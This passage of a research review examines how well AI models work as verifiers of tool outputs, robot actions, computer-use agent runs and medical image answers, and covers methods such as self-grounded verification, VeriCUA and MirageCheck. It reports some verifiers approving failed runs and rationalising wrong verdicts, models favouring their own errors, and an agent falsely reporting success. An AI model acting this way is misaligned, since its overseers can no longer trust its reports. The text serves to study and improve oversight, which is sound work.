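| Planner, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.65 |
| Detector, GPT-4o | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
| Detector, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.66 |

Reasoning raised the range of planner scores from 0.40–0.63 to 0.52–0.65. On the detector, reasoning helped Gemini 1.5 Pro but made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

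The checklist raised the planner score in all four comparisons with the unwarned prompt, including by 14 points for Gemini without reasoning. It did little for the detector. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of ways a planner can fail. The confidence score lowered F1 in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers suggest that raw scores require extra interpretation. The planner's score was also a poor guide because a robot that has crossed an empty room in five successful steps gets a perfect score even if its next step takes it into a table.

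Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. For a proportion near 0.68, the margin of error is about six points either way with a sample of 214 and about four with a sample of 490. F1 is not a proportion, so these margins are only a guide, and the researchers report none of their own. GPT-4o's eight detector scores all lie between 0.66 and 0.69, too close together to rank the prompts. Its planner scores were 12 to 16 points higher with reasoning for every prompt, a difference that is probably real.

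### What a detector score of 0.68 is worth

Sun and colleagues conclude that current models can identify silent tool failures. Whether the robot results support this depends on how many of the outputs deserved rejection and which verdict counted as the positive class, and their text gives neither. On balanced data, a verifier that always gives the positive verdict scores 0.67, as the first section showed. Every planner score is below that, and the best detector score is two points above it.

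The researchers grouped the detector outputs by number of mistakes, first counting mistakes on all objects and then only on those relevant to the task. Verifiers did better on outputs with more mistakes. Their accuracy on outputs with no mistakes was "extremely low" by either count. The researchers infer that the models can recognize a detector's mistakes but cannot separate task-critical ones from tolerable ones, so they reject acceptable outputs.

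The verifiers did reject acceptable outputs, even though the prompt told them to tolerate irrelevant mistakes. But they also rejected most outputs with no mistakes, which does not fit the rest of the explanation because those outputs contained no harmless mistake to misjudge. A verifier that rejected nearly everything without looking at the image would produce the same pattern. It would be wrong about nearly every flawless output and right more often as the number of mistakes increased, because an output with more mistakes is more likely to contain a critical one.

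"Reject" is also probably the positive class, given the very low accuracy on outputs with no mistakes about task-relevant objects. Under the labelling rule, these outputs should be accepted, so low accuracy on them means a very high false rejection rate. If "accept" had been the positive class, F1 would have been far below 0.68. The researchers' use of "false positive" for a correct output that the model rejects is consistent with this. With "reject" as the positive class, always answering "reject" would score 0.68 if about 110 of the 214 outputs should have been rejected.

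Very different verifiers can have an F1 of 0.68. If half the outputs are wrong, a verifier that rejects 68% of the wrong outputs and 32% of the acceptable ones has an F1 of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 68%. A verifier that rejects 95% of the wrong outputs and 84% of the acceptable ones has the same F1, but its balanced accuracy is 55.5%, close to chance. The error analysis suggests that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were closer to the second verifier, which rejects almost everything. So the conclusion holds for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 with the calculator, but the detector results do not support it.

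This strictness is surprising, since the verifiers of finished tasks and of models' own answers described earlier were too lenient. The prompt may have contributed, because it shows the verifier which objects the detector considered and discarded. In the example where the robot has to put an apple in the sink, the discarded objects include an apple. A verifier could easily take this for an object the detector missed, although the detector gave it a score of only 3 out of 100. A verifier might also reject an output for not mentioning the microwave that the robot needs next, even if no microwave is in view. These are guesses, and testing them would require the individual verdicts. The verifier also had only labels and scores to go on, whereas Liu and colleagues' system for satellite images requires tools to return evidence of how they reached a result.

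### Why a step forward is hard to judge

Sun and colleagues also compared the planner verdicts by type of action. The verifiers judged MoveAhead, a single step forward, less accurately than actions on objects, even though MoveAhead has fewer conditions for success. Only an obstacle can stop it, whereas picking something up requires the object to be in view and within reach, and the robot's hand to be empty. According to the researchers, a verifier can often predict the outcome of an object action from which objects are present, and this makes up for weak spatial reasoning. For MoveAhead, the verifier instead has to work out from a single picture whether there is free space in front of the robot.

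This explanation is plausible, but accuracy also depends on how often each type of action succeeds, and the researchers do not give those rates. In the recorded runs, closing an object and switching one off always succeeded, because the robot was still where it had just opened the object or switched it on. The researchers merged these actions with opening and switching on, partly to balance the verdicts within each category. Even so, a verifier that accepted every attempt to close an object would have been right each time without understanding the scene.

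The verifiers also had useful information in the text of the prompt. In one case, the record of recent actions showed that the robot had twice failed to open something and had stepped forward after each attempt. The model inferred that the robot had probably been trying to open a microwave from too far away. This was good reasoning, but it was based on the action record and required no spatial judgement from the image.

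Some of the verdicts counted as correct are doubtful. The simulator sometimes prevents the robot from putting an object on a surface it treats as cluttered, even though the image shows plenty of room. A verifier that read the image correctly and accepted the action would be marked wrong.

### Warnings in the middle of a task

In the calculator test, a short disclaimer improved most models' answers. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tried something similar on agents doing longer tasks. The 24 tasks used tools such as a file system, a travel-booking service or a trading interface, and each run contained at most one fault. The fault was either an explicit error or a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

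Across six models, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of the runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values may be coincidence.

Kraishan then added an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. This part of the study used Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. The instruction had no effect. Across both settings, the model noticed 60.6% of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction stops being effective when the model has to notice an anomaly while carrying out a plan, whereas Sun and colleagues asked for a judgement on one output at a time.

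Other differences between the studies could also explain the contrast. The disclaimer stated that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan only asked for a check. Kraishan also counted an error as noticed only if the agent wrote about it, so silent corrections, which were common in other experiments with a faulty calculator, would count as misses. And one sentence tested on two closely related models is weak evidence about prompts in general. Yang and colleagues' instructions to compare or verify results, described in the previous section, did reduce the use of wrong results somewhat. Still, a model's accuracy when asked to judge single outputs seems a poor guide to how often it will notice errors while it works.

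### Newer models as judges of an action

*Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (Bang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest successor to the planner test. The researchers gave models one image from ALFRED, a proposed action and its target object, and asked whether the action would succeed. OpenAI's o3 was right 86.8% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.4%, GPT-5 81.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51.6%. All five models now have newer versions.

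These scores look much better than GPT-4o's, but the two tests are hard to compare. Bang and colleagues report accuracy instead of F1 and do not state the share of successful actions. Many of their failed actions also came from a model acting at random in the simulator. A random action is likely to fail for an obvious reason, such as trying to pick up something on the far side of the room. A working planner seldom proposes such actions, and its failures tend to be less obvious.

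The difference in scores between models released within about a year of each other is more informative. Whatever the share of successful actions, always answering "yes" or always answering "no" must be right at least half the time, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the better of these two constant answers by at most 1.6 points. In a second simulated environment, it scored 38.3%, worse than the better constant answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.1%. Robots in that environment often act on objects that are not visible in the image, so a model that assumed unseen objects were out of reach would often be wrong. This may explain some of the low scores.

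Bang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples from the simulator, and it then predicted 96.8% of the ALFRED outcomes correctly. The information given to the verifier is therefore enough to predict most outcomes, and the simulator's quirks cannot explain most of the errors made by models without this training.

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a verifier's verdicts lead a household agent to better actions. The agent proposed 16 candidate actions at each step, a verifier judged each candidate five times, and the agent carried out the one with the most favourable verdicts. When the verifier was a small vision-language model without special training, the agent completed 44% of its tasks on a benchmark derived from ALFRED, the same as without a verifier. In another environment it completed 64%, compared with 65% without a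 verifier. A lack of good candidates was probably not the cause, because in the second environment ten candidates included at least one correct action 89% of the time, as judged by a stronger model. Both of the untrained verifiers tested had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large models.

Singhi and colleagues' verifier also had to apply a stricter standard. In one example, the robot has to put a book on "the large comfortable lounging spot", which means the sofa, and the agent proposes looking for an armchair. This would be acceptable under Sun and colleagues' rule because the robot can easily do it, but Singhi and colleagues count it as an error because it does not advance the task.

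They also checked how much the verifier depended on the image. After training, a verifier that received only text did about as well as one that also saw the camera view. The agent completed 71% of tasks with either verifier in one environment, and 47.5% with text alone compared with 49% with both in the other. The text included the agent's own reasoning, which describes the scene, so an agent that misread the scene could pass its mistake on to the verifier. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison for their planner test, where the prompt also described the room in words, so their results don't show how much GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro relied on the image when they judged an action.

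## Judging from images whether an action worked

The planner test asked a model to predict whether a robot's next action would succeed. After the action, the question looks easier, because the result should be visible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA²*, use such a check in a system for a simulated robot arm. A planner splits an instruction into subtasks with one verb each, such as "pick up the bowl" and "place the bowl on the stove". At intervals of 20 steps, a small VLM receives two videos of the scene and answers a yes-or-no question that depends on the verb:

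- Pick up: has the arm grasped the object "or anything else" and lifted it off any surface?
- Place: is the object or anything else now at the named location, with the gripper away from it?
- Open, close, turn on, turn off: is the target, or anything else, fully open, fully closed, powered up or powered down?

Taken literally, the words "or anything else" mean that an arm holding the wrong bowl passes. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the wording. They may have chosen it because some of their tasks involve objects absent from the verifier's training videos, such as a bottle of the Chinese liquor Moutai.

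When the verifier answers "yes", the arm moves on to the next subtask, so after a false acceptance it may try to place a bowl it never picked up. After a false rejection, it keeps repeating work it has already finished. When the researchers rebuilt an earlier system, Agentic Robot, with their own models, it never succeeded at five of the ten tasks in the hardest setting. They report that in many runs the verifier kept judging the first subtask a failure, but they give no accuracy figure for the verifier, so we cannot tell how often the arm had really failed.

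### How often verifiers approve failed runs

Andrade and colleagues measured such errors in about 1,300 runs by agents that operate computers. (The figures here come from the November 2026 revision of their paper.) The runs came from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on imitation shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites, and OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 47% of the web tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate computers, succeeded in 22% of the desktop tasks. The researchers also used a robot benchmark, robomimic, but only to test whether a verifier helps the robot.

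Each verifier received the task and the whole run as alternating screenshots and actions, without the agent's reasoning. It answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", and the researchers counted partial success as failure. The benchmarks' scripts supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers first repaired the VisualWebArena scripts, which raised the share of successful runs the scripts recognised from 58% to 92% in a separate set labelled by people.

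Besides the two error rates, the paper reports a bias score:

b = (1/n) Σ (v_i − r_i)

where v_i is the verifier's verdict on run i and r_i is the script's, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. A false acceptance adds 1 to the sum and a false rejection subtracts 1, so b is zero when the two errors are equally common. Averaged over the two benchmarks, it was positive for all 14 model configurations, from 8 percentage points for GPT-5 to 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This is the agreement bias mentioned in the first section.

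Each cell below gives the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and accuracy.

| Verifier | Web runs | Desktop runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74% / 9% / 56% | 58% / 0% / 55% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69% / 6% / 59% | 51% / 1% / 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% / 15% / 62% | 54% / 0% / 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% / 10% / 65% | 37% / 3% / 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53% / 14% / 65% | 44% / 0% / 66% |
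| GPT-4.1 | 48% / 12% / 67% | 24% / 7% / 80% |
| o4-mini | 41% / 11% / 73% | 17% / 13% / 84% |
| GPT-5 | 29% / 17% / 77% | 14% / 10% / 87% |

Since 78% of the desktop runs failed, a verifier that always answered "failure" would be 78% accurate on them. Five of the eight models in the table did worse. Stronger models were less biased, but even GPT-5 approved more than a quarter of the failed web runs. All of these models now have successors.

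Runs by stronger agents were harder to judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 72% of the failed web runs by the Gemini 2.5 agent, compared with 58% of those by an agent built on GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 53% of its own agent's failures and 37% of the failures of each of the two weaker agents. A model's preference for its own work could explain the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the one for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the quality of the runs probably matters more.

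Weak agents often fail in obvious ways. Desktop runs of more than 30 steps nearly always failed, sometimes after the agent opened irrelevant programs or deleted files. Three verifiers accepted an average of 11% of these failures, compared with 59% of failures in runs of up to ten steps. A test that relies on a weak agent will therefore make a verifier look better than it is.

### Reasoning that defends the wrong verdict

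In one failed web run, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It put an item in the cart without comparing prices and never checked out. The verifier justified these actions in its step-by-step reasoning and approved the run. In another case, the verifier approved an answer from the agent that nothing in the run supported.

So it is not surprising that asking for reasoning helped little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web runs, the false acceptance rate was 56% without written reasoning and 53% with it. Switching on the model's extended reasoning lowered it to 45%. Andrade and colleagues tried several other remedies:

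- Removing the "partial success" option made things worse, with a false acceptance rate of 64%. The middle option apparently gives the model somewhere to put runs it would otherwise pass.
- An earlier evaluation prompt with criteria written for this kind of task lowered the rate to 47%, but false rejections rose from 10% to 17%.
- A majority vote over eight verdicts gave 52%. Voting strengthens whichever verdict the model gives more often, and on failed web runs a single verdict was correct only 48% of the time.
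- In a test on part of the web runs, the model rated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers used labelled runs to recalibrate the scores. The false acceptance rate fell only from 63% to 60%. About 74% of the scores were bunched at the top of the scale, and recalibration cannot separate runs that have the same score.

The models did seem to have information about what a good run looks like. When the same model was asked how to buy the cheapest product, without being shown a run, its answer would include comparing prices. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings leads models to favor approval over truth, and that models cannot always retrieve relevant information when a question is presented in an unfamiliar way. They tested neither explanation, but the second suggested a remedy.

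### Stating the standard before seeing the attempt

The remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two calls.

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, from before the agent has done anything. It describes how people typically accomplish such a task.
2. In a separate call, the model receives the task, the full run and its own description, with a warning that the description may contain irrelevant material. It then reasons about the run and gives a verdict.

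In symbols:

k ~ P(· | q, s₁)

v ~ P(· | q, τ, k)

q is the task, s₁ the first screenshot, k the description, τ the run and v the verdict, and "~" means the model generates the item on the left given the items after the bar. An ordinary verifier generates v from q and τ alone. The first line does not include τ, so the model cannot adjust its standard to what the agent did. In the shopping example, the two-step verifier noticed that the agent had not compared prices and rejected the run.

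For the web runs, the table gives each rate before and after the change.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74% → 58% | 9% → 16% | 56% → 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69% → 38% | 6% → 16% | 59% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% → 29% | 10% → 16% | 65% → 76% |
| o4-mini | 41% → 27% | 11% → 14% | 73% → 79% |
| GPT-5 | 29% → 19% | 17% → 19% | 77% → 81% |

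Separating the description from the verdict matters more than the description itself. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both in a single call, its false acceptance rate was 51%, only slightly below the original 53%. Using two calls without rewriting the prompts lowered it to 33%, and a prompt written for the first call lowered it to 29%. According to Andrade and colleagues, a model that can already see the run tends to describe a standard that fits that run.

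The source of the description mattered less. A description written by the weaker Flash-Lite model gave 31%, and three descriptions from different model families together gave 24%. Giving an ordinary verifier a web search tool did not help (56%).

The method does more than make verifiers stricter, although false rejections rose for every model in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy on the web runs rose from 68.5% to 77.5%, which a uniform shift towards rejection would not normally produce. For comparison, the researchers took eight ordinary verdicts per run and used 605 labelled runs to choose how many approvals a run needed to pass, which gave a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. Some of the new false rejections are debatable, because the scripts can be too lenient, as the first section showed.

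The researchers then let the verifier send its objections to an agent as it worked. On VisualWebArena, the agent completed 45% of the tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary verifier and 54% with a self-grounded one. An appendix still gives the gain as 5 points. The agent with the ordinary verifier used 1.5 times as many tokens as the agent alone, and the self-grounded version used 2.2 times as many. On OSWorld, success rose from 22% to 24% with the ordinary verifier and 27% with the self-grounded one.

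False rejections did little harm here because the agent could continue working. The self-grounded verifier rejected successful work in 7.4% of the web tasks, but only 0.8% of the tasks turned from success to failure as a result.

The robot result is less certain. In robomimic, an arm has to fit an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a wrench on it. It succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts (24%) without a verifier, 8 of 50 (16%) with an ordinary verifier and 16 of 50 (32%) with a self-grounded one. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

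Many of the remaining errors come from misreading the images. In one run, the agent and the verifier both miscounted the elements in a picture. In another, the agent clicked the wrong small button and posted a comment in the wrong place, and the verifier missed the mistake. A clear standard does not help a verifier that cannot tell from the images whether the run meets it. This limit is also relevant to medical images, where Jin and colleagues used the method as a baseline.

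### What a screenshot cannot show

Screenshots sometimes do not show whether an action worked. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a name in a document and save the file. In one run, the agent does both. In another, it corrects the name and presses "save", but the save fails without a warning. If the editor does not mark unsaved changes, both runs can produce the same screenshots and actions. A verifier that receives nothing else cannot tell the runs apart, however well it reasons. Reading the file from the disk would show whether the correction was saved.

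Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a verifier called VAGEN that can look for such evidence itself. A language model first condenses the agent's record into a list of what the agent saw and did, leaving out its plans and opinions. The verifier then works through up to three stages, stopping once it has enough evidence.

1. It judges from the final screenshot and the list of actions, without using any tools.
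2. If that is not enough, it calls up earlier screenshots of its own choosing.
3. If the screenshots do not settle the question, it probes the computer by running shell commands or Python code, or by operating the interface as the agent did.

For a task such as buying a book, the verifier can open the shop's order page and look for the purchase. This takes far fewer steps than searching, ordering and paying. In the desktop tests, VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps and the agent 28.5.

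The desktop tests covered 361 OSWorld tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier. VAGEN agreed with human evaluators on 92.9% of the runs. ZeroGUI, a verifier that received the last 15 screenshots, agreed on 83.7%, and ProRe, an earlier system that also probes the computer, on 87.3%. The published precision and recall imply false acceptance rates of about 11% for VAGEN, 25% for ZeroGUI and 19% for ProRe. VAGEN did about as well on runs by UI-TARS (93.4%), so its accuracy does not depend on judging its own model's work.

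These figures depend heavily on whether people or scripts supply the verdicts treated as correct. Measured against the benchmark's scripts, VAGEN's accuracy on the same Claude runs was 83.1%, and its false acceptance rate works out at about 31%. The scripts passed 55.9% of the runs, while the human evaluators passed about 66%. Many of VAGEN's apparent false acceptances were therefore successful runs that the scripts had marked as failures.

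Removing VAGEN's three probing tools lowered its accuracy against the scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%, close to ZeroGUI's 77.2%. Most of that loss came from losing the ability to operate the interface. Removing only shell commands and Python lowered accuracy to 82.0%, a difference too small to interpret with 361 runs. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, where VAGEN had no shell or Python, it scored 93.1% to ProRe's 91.4%, a difference of two runs out of 116.

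### Requirements and stored evidence

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the verifier a stricter procedure. VeriCUA first inspects the device to find out which applications, folders and databases it has. Then it writes a rubric, a list of requirements that can each be checked separately. If the user asked the agent to save a note, the note must exist and contain the requested text. The folder where the application keeps its notes is where the verifier can look, but it isn't a separate requirement.

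VeriCUA checks each requirement either through the interface, for example by taking a fresh screenshot, or by running code that reads files, databases and settings. Fixed rules then turn the findings into a verdict. One confirming read of stored data is enough to establish a requirement, but refuting it takes two separate checks. The agent's report that it has finished can guide the search but cannot establish a requirement. A run passes if every mandatory requirement holds and fails if any is refuted. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

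In an AndroidWorld task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler verifiers approved the result, but VeriCUA read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the run.

One of the simpler verifiers was a VLM that saw only the final screenshot. The other was a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell gives the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and accuracy against the benchmark's official script.

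| Environment | Final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% / 30.3% / 78.4% | 16.9% / 15.2% / 82.4% | 7.7% / 12.1% / 90.5% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% / 25.0% / 73.4% | 25.9% / 21.9% / 75.9% | 13.9% / 28.7% / 79.5% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% / 40.0% / 71.6% | 21.7% / 27.5% / 76.9% | 5.4% / 40.0% / 86.4% |

VeriCUA abstained on 18% to 30% of the runs, and the table counts every abstention as a rejection, which lowers false acceptances and raises false rejections. On the runs it decided, its accuracy was 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6%. A verifier given only the final screenshot is also a weak baseline, since many verifiers are given the whole run.

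VeriCUA lost most of its advantage when it had only a recording of the run. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, its balanced accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 88.2% for a single call to the same model with the last few screenshots. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA scored 68.3% and the single call 65.2%, but a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%. VeriCUA used about ten times as many tokens per recording as three simpler judges combined. This extra work gives the verifier access to stored data when it has a live device, but with a recording it can only spend longer examining the same material.

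### When the verifier's own tools fail

The file searches, scripts and database queries that a verifier uses can also make silent errors. If an agent's tools need a verifier, so do the verifier's tools, and there seems to be no natural place to stop adding verifiers.

This problem arises in practice with the generated scripts, which the model wrote without first inspecting the application. According to Sun, Yu and colleagues, such scripts can look for data in the wrong place. In ScienceBoard, the scripts accepted 21.7% of the failed runs, not much better than a verifier with one screenshot. ProRe has a similar weakness. Cui and colleagues report that the model that plans its probes cannot see the run or the computer, so it sometimes invents things to check.

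The uneven rules in VeriCUA guard against some of these errors. If a search finds a note with the right text, the note almost certainly exists, but if it finds nothing, the agent may have failed to save the note or the search may have covered the wrong folder. A second, different check helps show which happened. Variety also helped when the researchers ran the whole verifier several times on each AndroidWorld run. Sets of passes that included one with access to images agreed better with the official scripts than the same number of passes without one, which fits Tao and Yin's results on repeated queries.

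A verifier that operates the computer can also alter the evidence. For example, it could save a file that the agent forgot to save. VeriCUA can use only a fixed set of read-only commands, and it compares the stored data before and after its checks. VAGEN has no such restriction by default, but its developers forbid changes to files and settings when they run it repeatedly on the same machine.

The official scripts also make mistakes. About 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances on OSWorld were runs that the script had wrongly failed. In a separate audit of 814 recordings, VeriCUA disagreed with the official label on 81. A model from another family, which was shown neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA on 51 of these and with the label on 20, and was uncertain about the other 10. But that model had only the agent's log and up to ten screenshots, so its judgements may also be wrong.

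The regress rules out certainty, but a fallible check can still be useful if it tends to fail in different cases from the agent. The best evidence comes from a comparison on 74 AndroidWorld runs, where VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could use only the interface and 82% with code that read files and databases. The number of false acceptances stayed at three, and each additional correct verdict relied on reading stored data.

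## When the verifier repeats the error it is checking

A verifier that judges an answer about a picture often has only the picture the agent saw, with no second source like the stored data that VeriCUA reads. If the verifier is also the same model as the agent, it may misread the picture in the same way. Such a check is useful only if checking an answer is easier than producing it.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

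For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. Solving x³ + x = 30 takes some algebra or trial and error, but checking the answer 3 takes one substitution: 27 + 3 = 30. A wrong answer fails this test whatever mistake produced it, so the checker doesn't have to find the mistake.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit of checking with the generation-verification gap:

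gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers, g is the verifier, and J is the average quality of a set of answers. û_g is the score the verifier gives an answer, and w turns this score into a weight. The gap is J after weighting minus J before weighting. A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives each answer a weight of 1 or 0.

For such verdicts, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a simpler measure called verifier gain. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. If p is the share of all answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and a the false acceptance rate, this works out as

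gain = p(1 − p)(t − a) / (pt + (1 − p)a)

The gain from a verifier is positive only if it accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, which is the same as a balanced accuracy above 50%. A verifier that accepts 90% of each adds nothing.

Song and colleagues found that the gap depends heavily on the task. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% unaided, and filtering by its own verdicts added 17.0 points. The three smaller models gained nothing, although the rules for checking a Sudoku are simple. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for all four models, since a model that doesn't know a fact cannot check it either. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with newer text models, which gained more from verification in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on knowledge.

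An answer about a picture can be more like an answer to a trivia question than a solution to an equation, because the verifier can't check it by substituting it back in. Suppose a model says that a mass on a chest X-ray is in the left lung when it is in the right. The verifier has to find the mass and work out which side it is on, which is what the model failed to do the first time.

### Wrong answers about medical images

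Jin and colleagues tested this argument with an audit called VeriMap, which covers six open-weight VLMs with up to about 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context.

The verifiers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. They also accepted about 81% of the correct answers, so their balanced accuracy was only 55.2%. In a sample where 41% of the answers were correct, the formula above gives a gain of roughly three points. False acceptances were more common than false rejections in 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations.

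To test whether authorship matters, the researchers had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it which model had written them. The resulting 122,364 verdicts are the basis for the first section's finding that models favour their own errors. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, by a factor ranging from 2.3 for Lingshu-7B to 8.5 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. At those two extremes, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% or 93% of its own.

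A model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong, seems to explain part of the effect but not all of it. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, this preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers on average (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). The difference varied from −7 to +26 points across the six models, too widely to say much about any one of them. The rest of the effect could come from shared blind spots or from a familiar style of answer, but the experiment cannot separate these.

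### Changing the image and hiding the answer

The verifier may accept wrong answers because it pays too little attention to the image. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and type of task. The verifier still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers it had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. Changing the image therefore affected the verdicts, but it reduced acceptance of wrong and correct answers at nearly the same rate. The replacement image may also have shown the same finding as the original, in which case accepting the answer again would be reasonable.

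Directing the verifier to the relevant part of the image did not clearly help either. For 194 cases, the researchers used expert annotations to mark the relevant region or crop the image to it. Marking lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of correct answers by 6.4. Cropping lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of correct answers by 23.8, although the sample is too small to be sure that cropping affects correct answers more.

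Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Aha Moment Revisited* that seeing the image can make a model worse at choosing among its own answers. They had small vision-language models write four answers to each of 754 geometry questions and then choose the best one. VLAA-Thinker-3B was right 44.2% of the time with a single answer. When it chose among four, it was right 27.5% of the time with the diagram and 31.6% without it. A majority vote was right 46.4% of the time. Of the five models trained with reinforcement learning, two chose better without the diagram and three chose slightly better with it. For four of the five, the majority vote was more accurate than selection with the diagram.

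Most of these errors do not depend on the verifier being swayed by the proposed answer. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a separate sample of 1,503 wrong answers, the new answer was correct only 8.3% of the time.

The proposed answer can still influence the verdict. When the researchers showed Phi-4-Multimodal two different answers to the same question, one at a time, it accepted both in 73.3% of 255 cases. It did so even for 63 of the 68 pairs in which one answer was "yes" and the other "no". Hiding the answer would prevent this contradiction, but the model would often still misread the image.

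### Testing one visible difference

MirageCheck, Jin and colleagues' remedy, replaces the question "is this answer correct?" with a narrower one about what the image shows. It applies only to answers that the plain verifier has accepted. In an invented example, the verifier has accepted the wrong answer "left lung" when asked which lung contains a mass. An "L" on the X-ray marks the patient's left side.

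The model first answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer. Suppose it now says "right lung". Three steps follow, each in a fresh context:

1. Contrast. The model receives both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that separates them: "Is the mass on the same side as the letter L or on the opposite side?"
2. Measure. The model receives the image and this question, but neither answer. It records that the mass is on the opposite side.
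3. Bind. The model receives this record and the two answers in random order, without being told which one came first. It picks the answer that fits the record, "right lung". Since this is not the original answer, MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

The second answer only determines what to look for. In a comparison on two of the datasets, accuracy stayed at 63.0% when the second answer was treated as a vote against the first. Basing the decision on the recorded observation instead raised accuracy to 64.3% and lowered false acceptance from 63.2% to 48.3%.

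The next table averages the results over the six models and five datasets. CausalLens and ClearSight are existing methods that increase the influence of the image while the model writes. Self-grounded verification is the two-call method described in the previous section. The false rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
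|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verification | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| Solve again and compare | 89.9% | 5.6% | 52.2% |
| ClearSight | 69.9% | 21.5% | 54.3% |
| CausalLens | 64.4% | 26.5% | 54.6% |
| Self-grounded verification | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

These figures come from the per-model results in the November 2026 revision of the paper, and they match the 14.6-point reduction that Jin and colleagues report relative to self-grounded verification. The paper's main table, arranged by dataset, gives false acceptance rates of 72.9% for plain verification, 58.9% for self-grounded verification and 39.5% for MirageCheck, a reduction of 19.4 points from self-grounded verification. MirageCheck has the lowest rate in both sets of results. The two sets average the same 30 combinations and should agree, but the paper does not explain why they differ.

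Despite this improvement, MirageCheck rejects almost twice as many correct answers as plain verification, and its balanced accuracy is still below 60%. On MedXpert-QA, which tests expert-level medical reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 51.8%, slightly below that of plain verification. It also needs about nine model calls per answer. A majority vote over nine plain verdicts uses about as many calls but had a higher false acceptance rate, at 76.0% compared with 55.8% for MirageCheck in the cases where both methods returned a verdict.

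MirageCheck does more than make the verifier stricter. Withdrawing acceptances at random lowers t and a in the same proportion and moves balanced accuracy towards 50%, so it cannot produce the improvement in the table. The researchers' own control for this is less convincing. They say it makes as many rejections as MirageCheck, but its error rates imply that it withdrew fewer than a tenth of the acceptances. On the same dataset, MirageCheck withdrew 44% of the false acceptances and 19% of the correct ones.

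The source of some of MirageCheck's corrections is also unclear. The three steps need a second answer that differs from the first, but solving the problem again usually repeats the error. On that dataset, withdrawing an acceptance whenever one fresh answer disagreed with the original removed only about 10% of the false acceptances. The published description of the steps does not explain the gap between 10% and 44%.

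### Five rounds of correction

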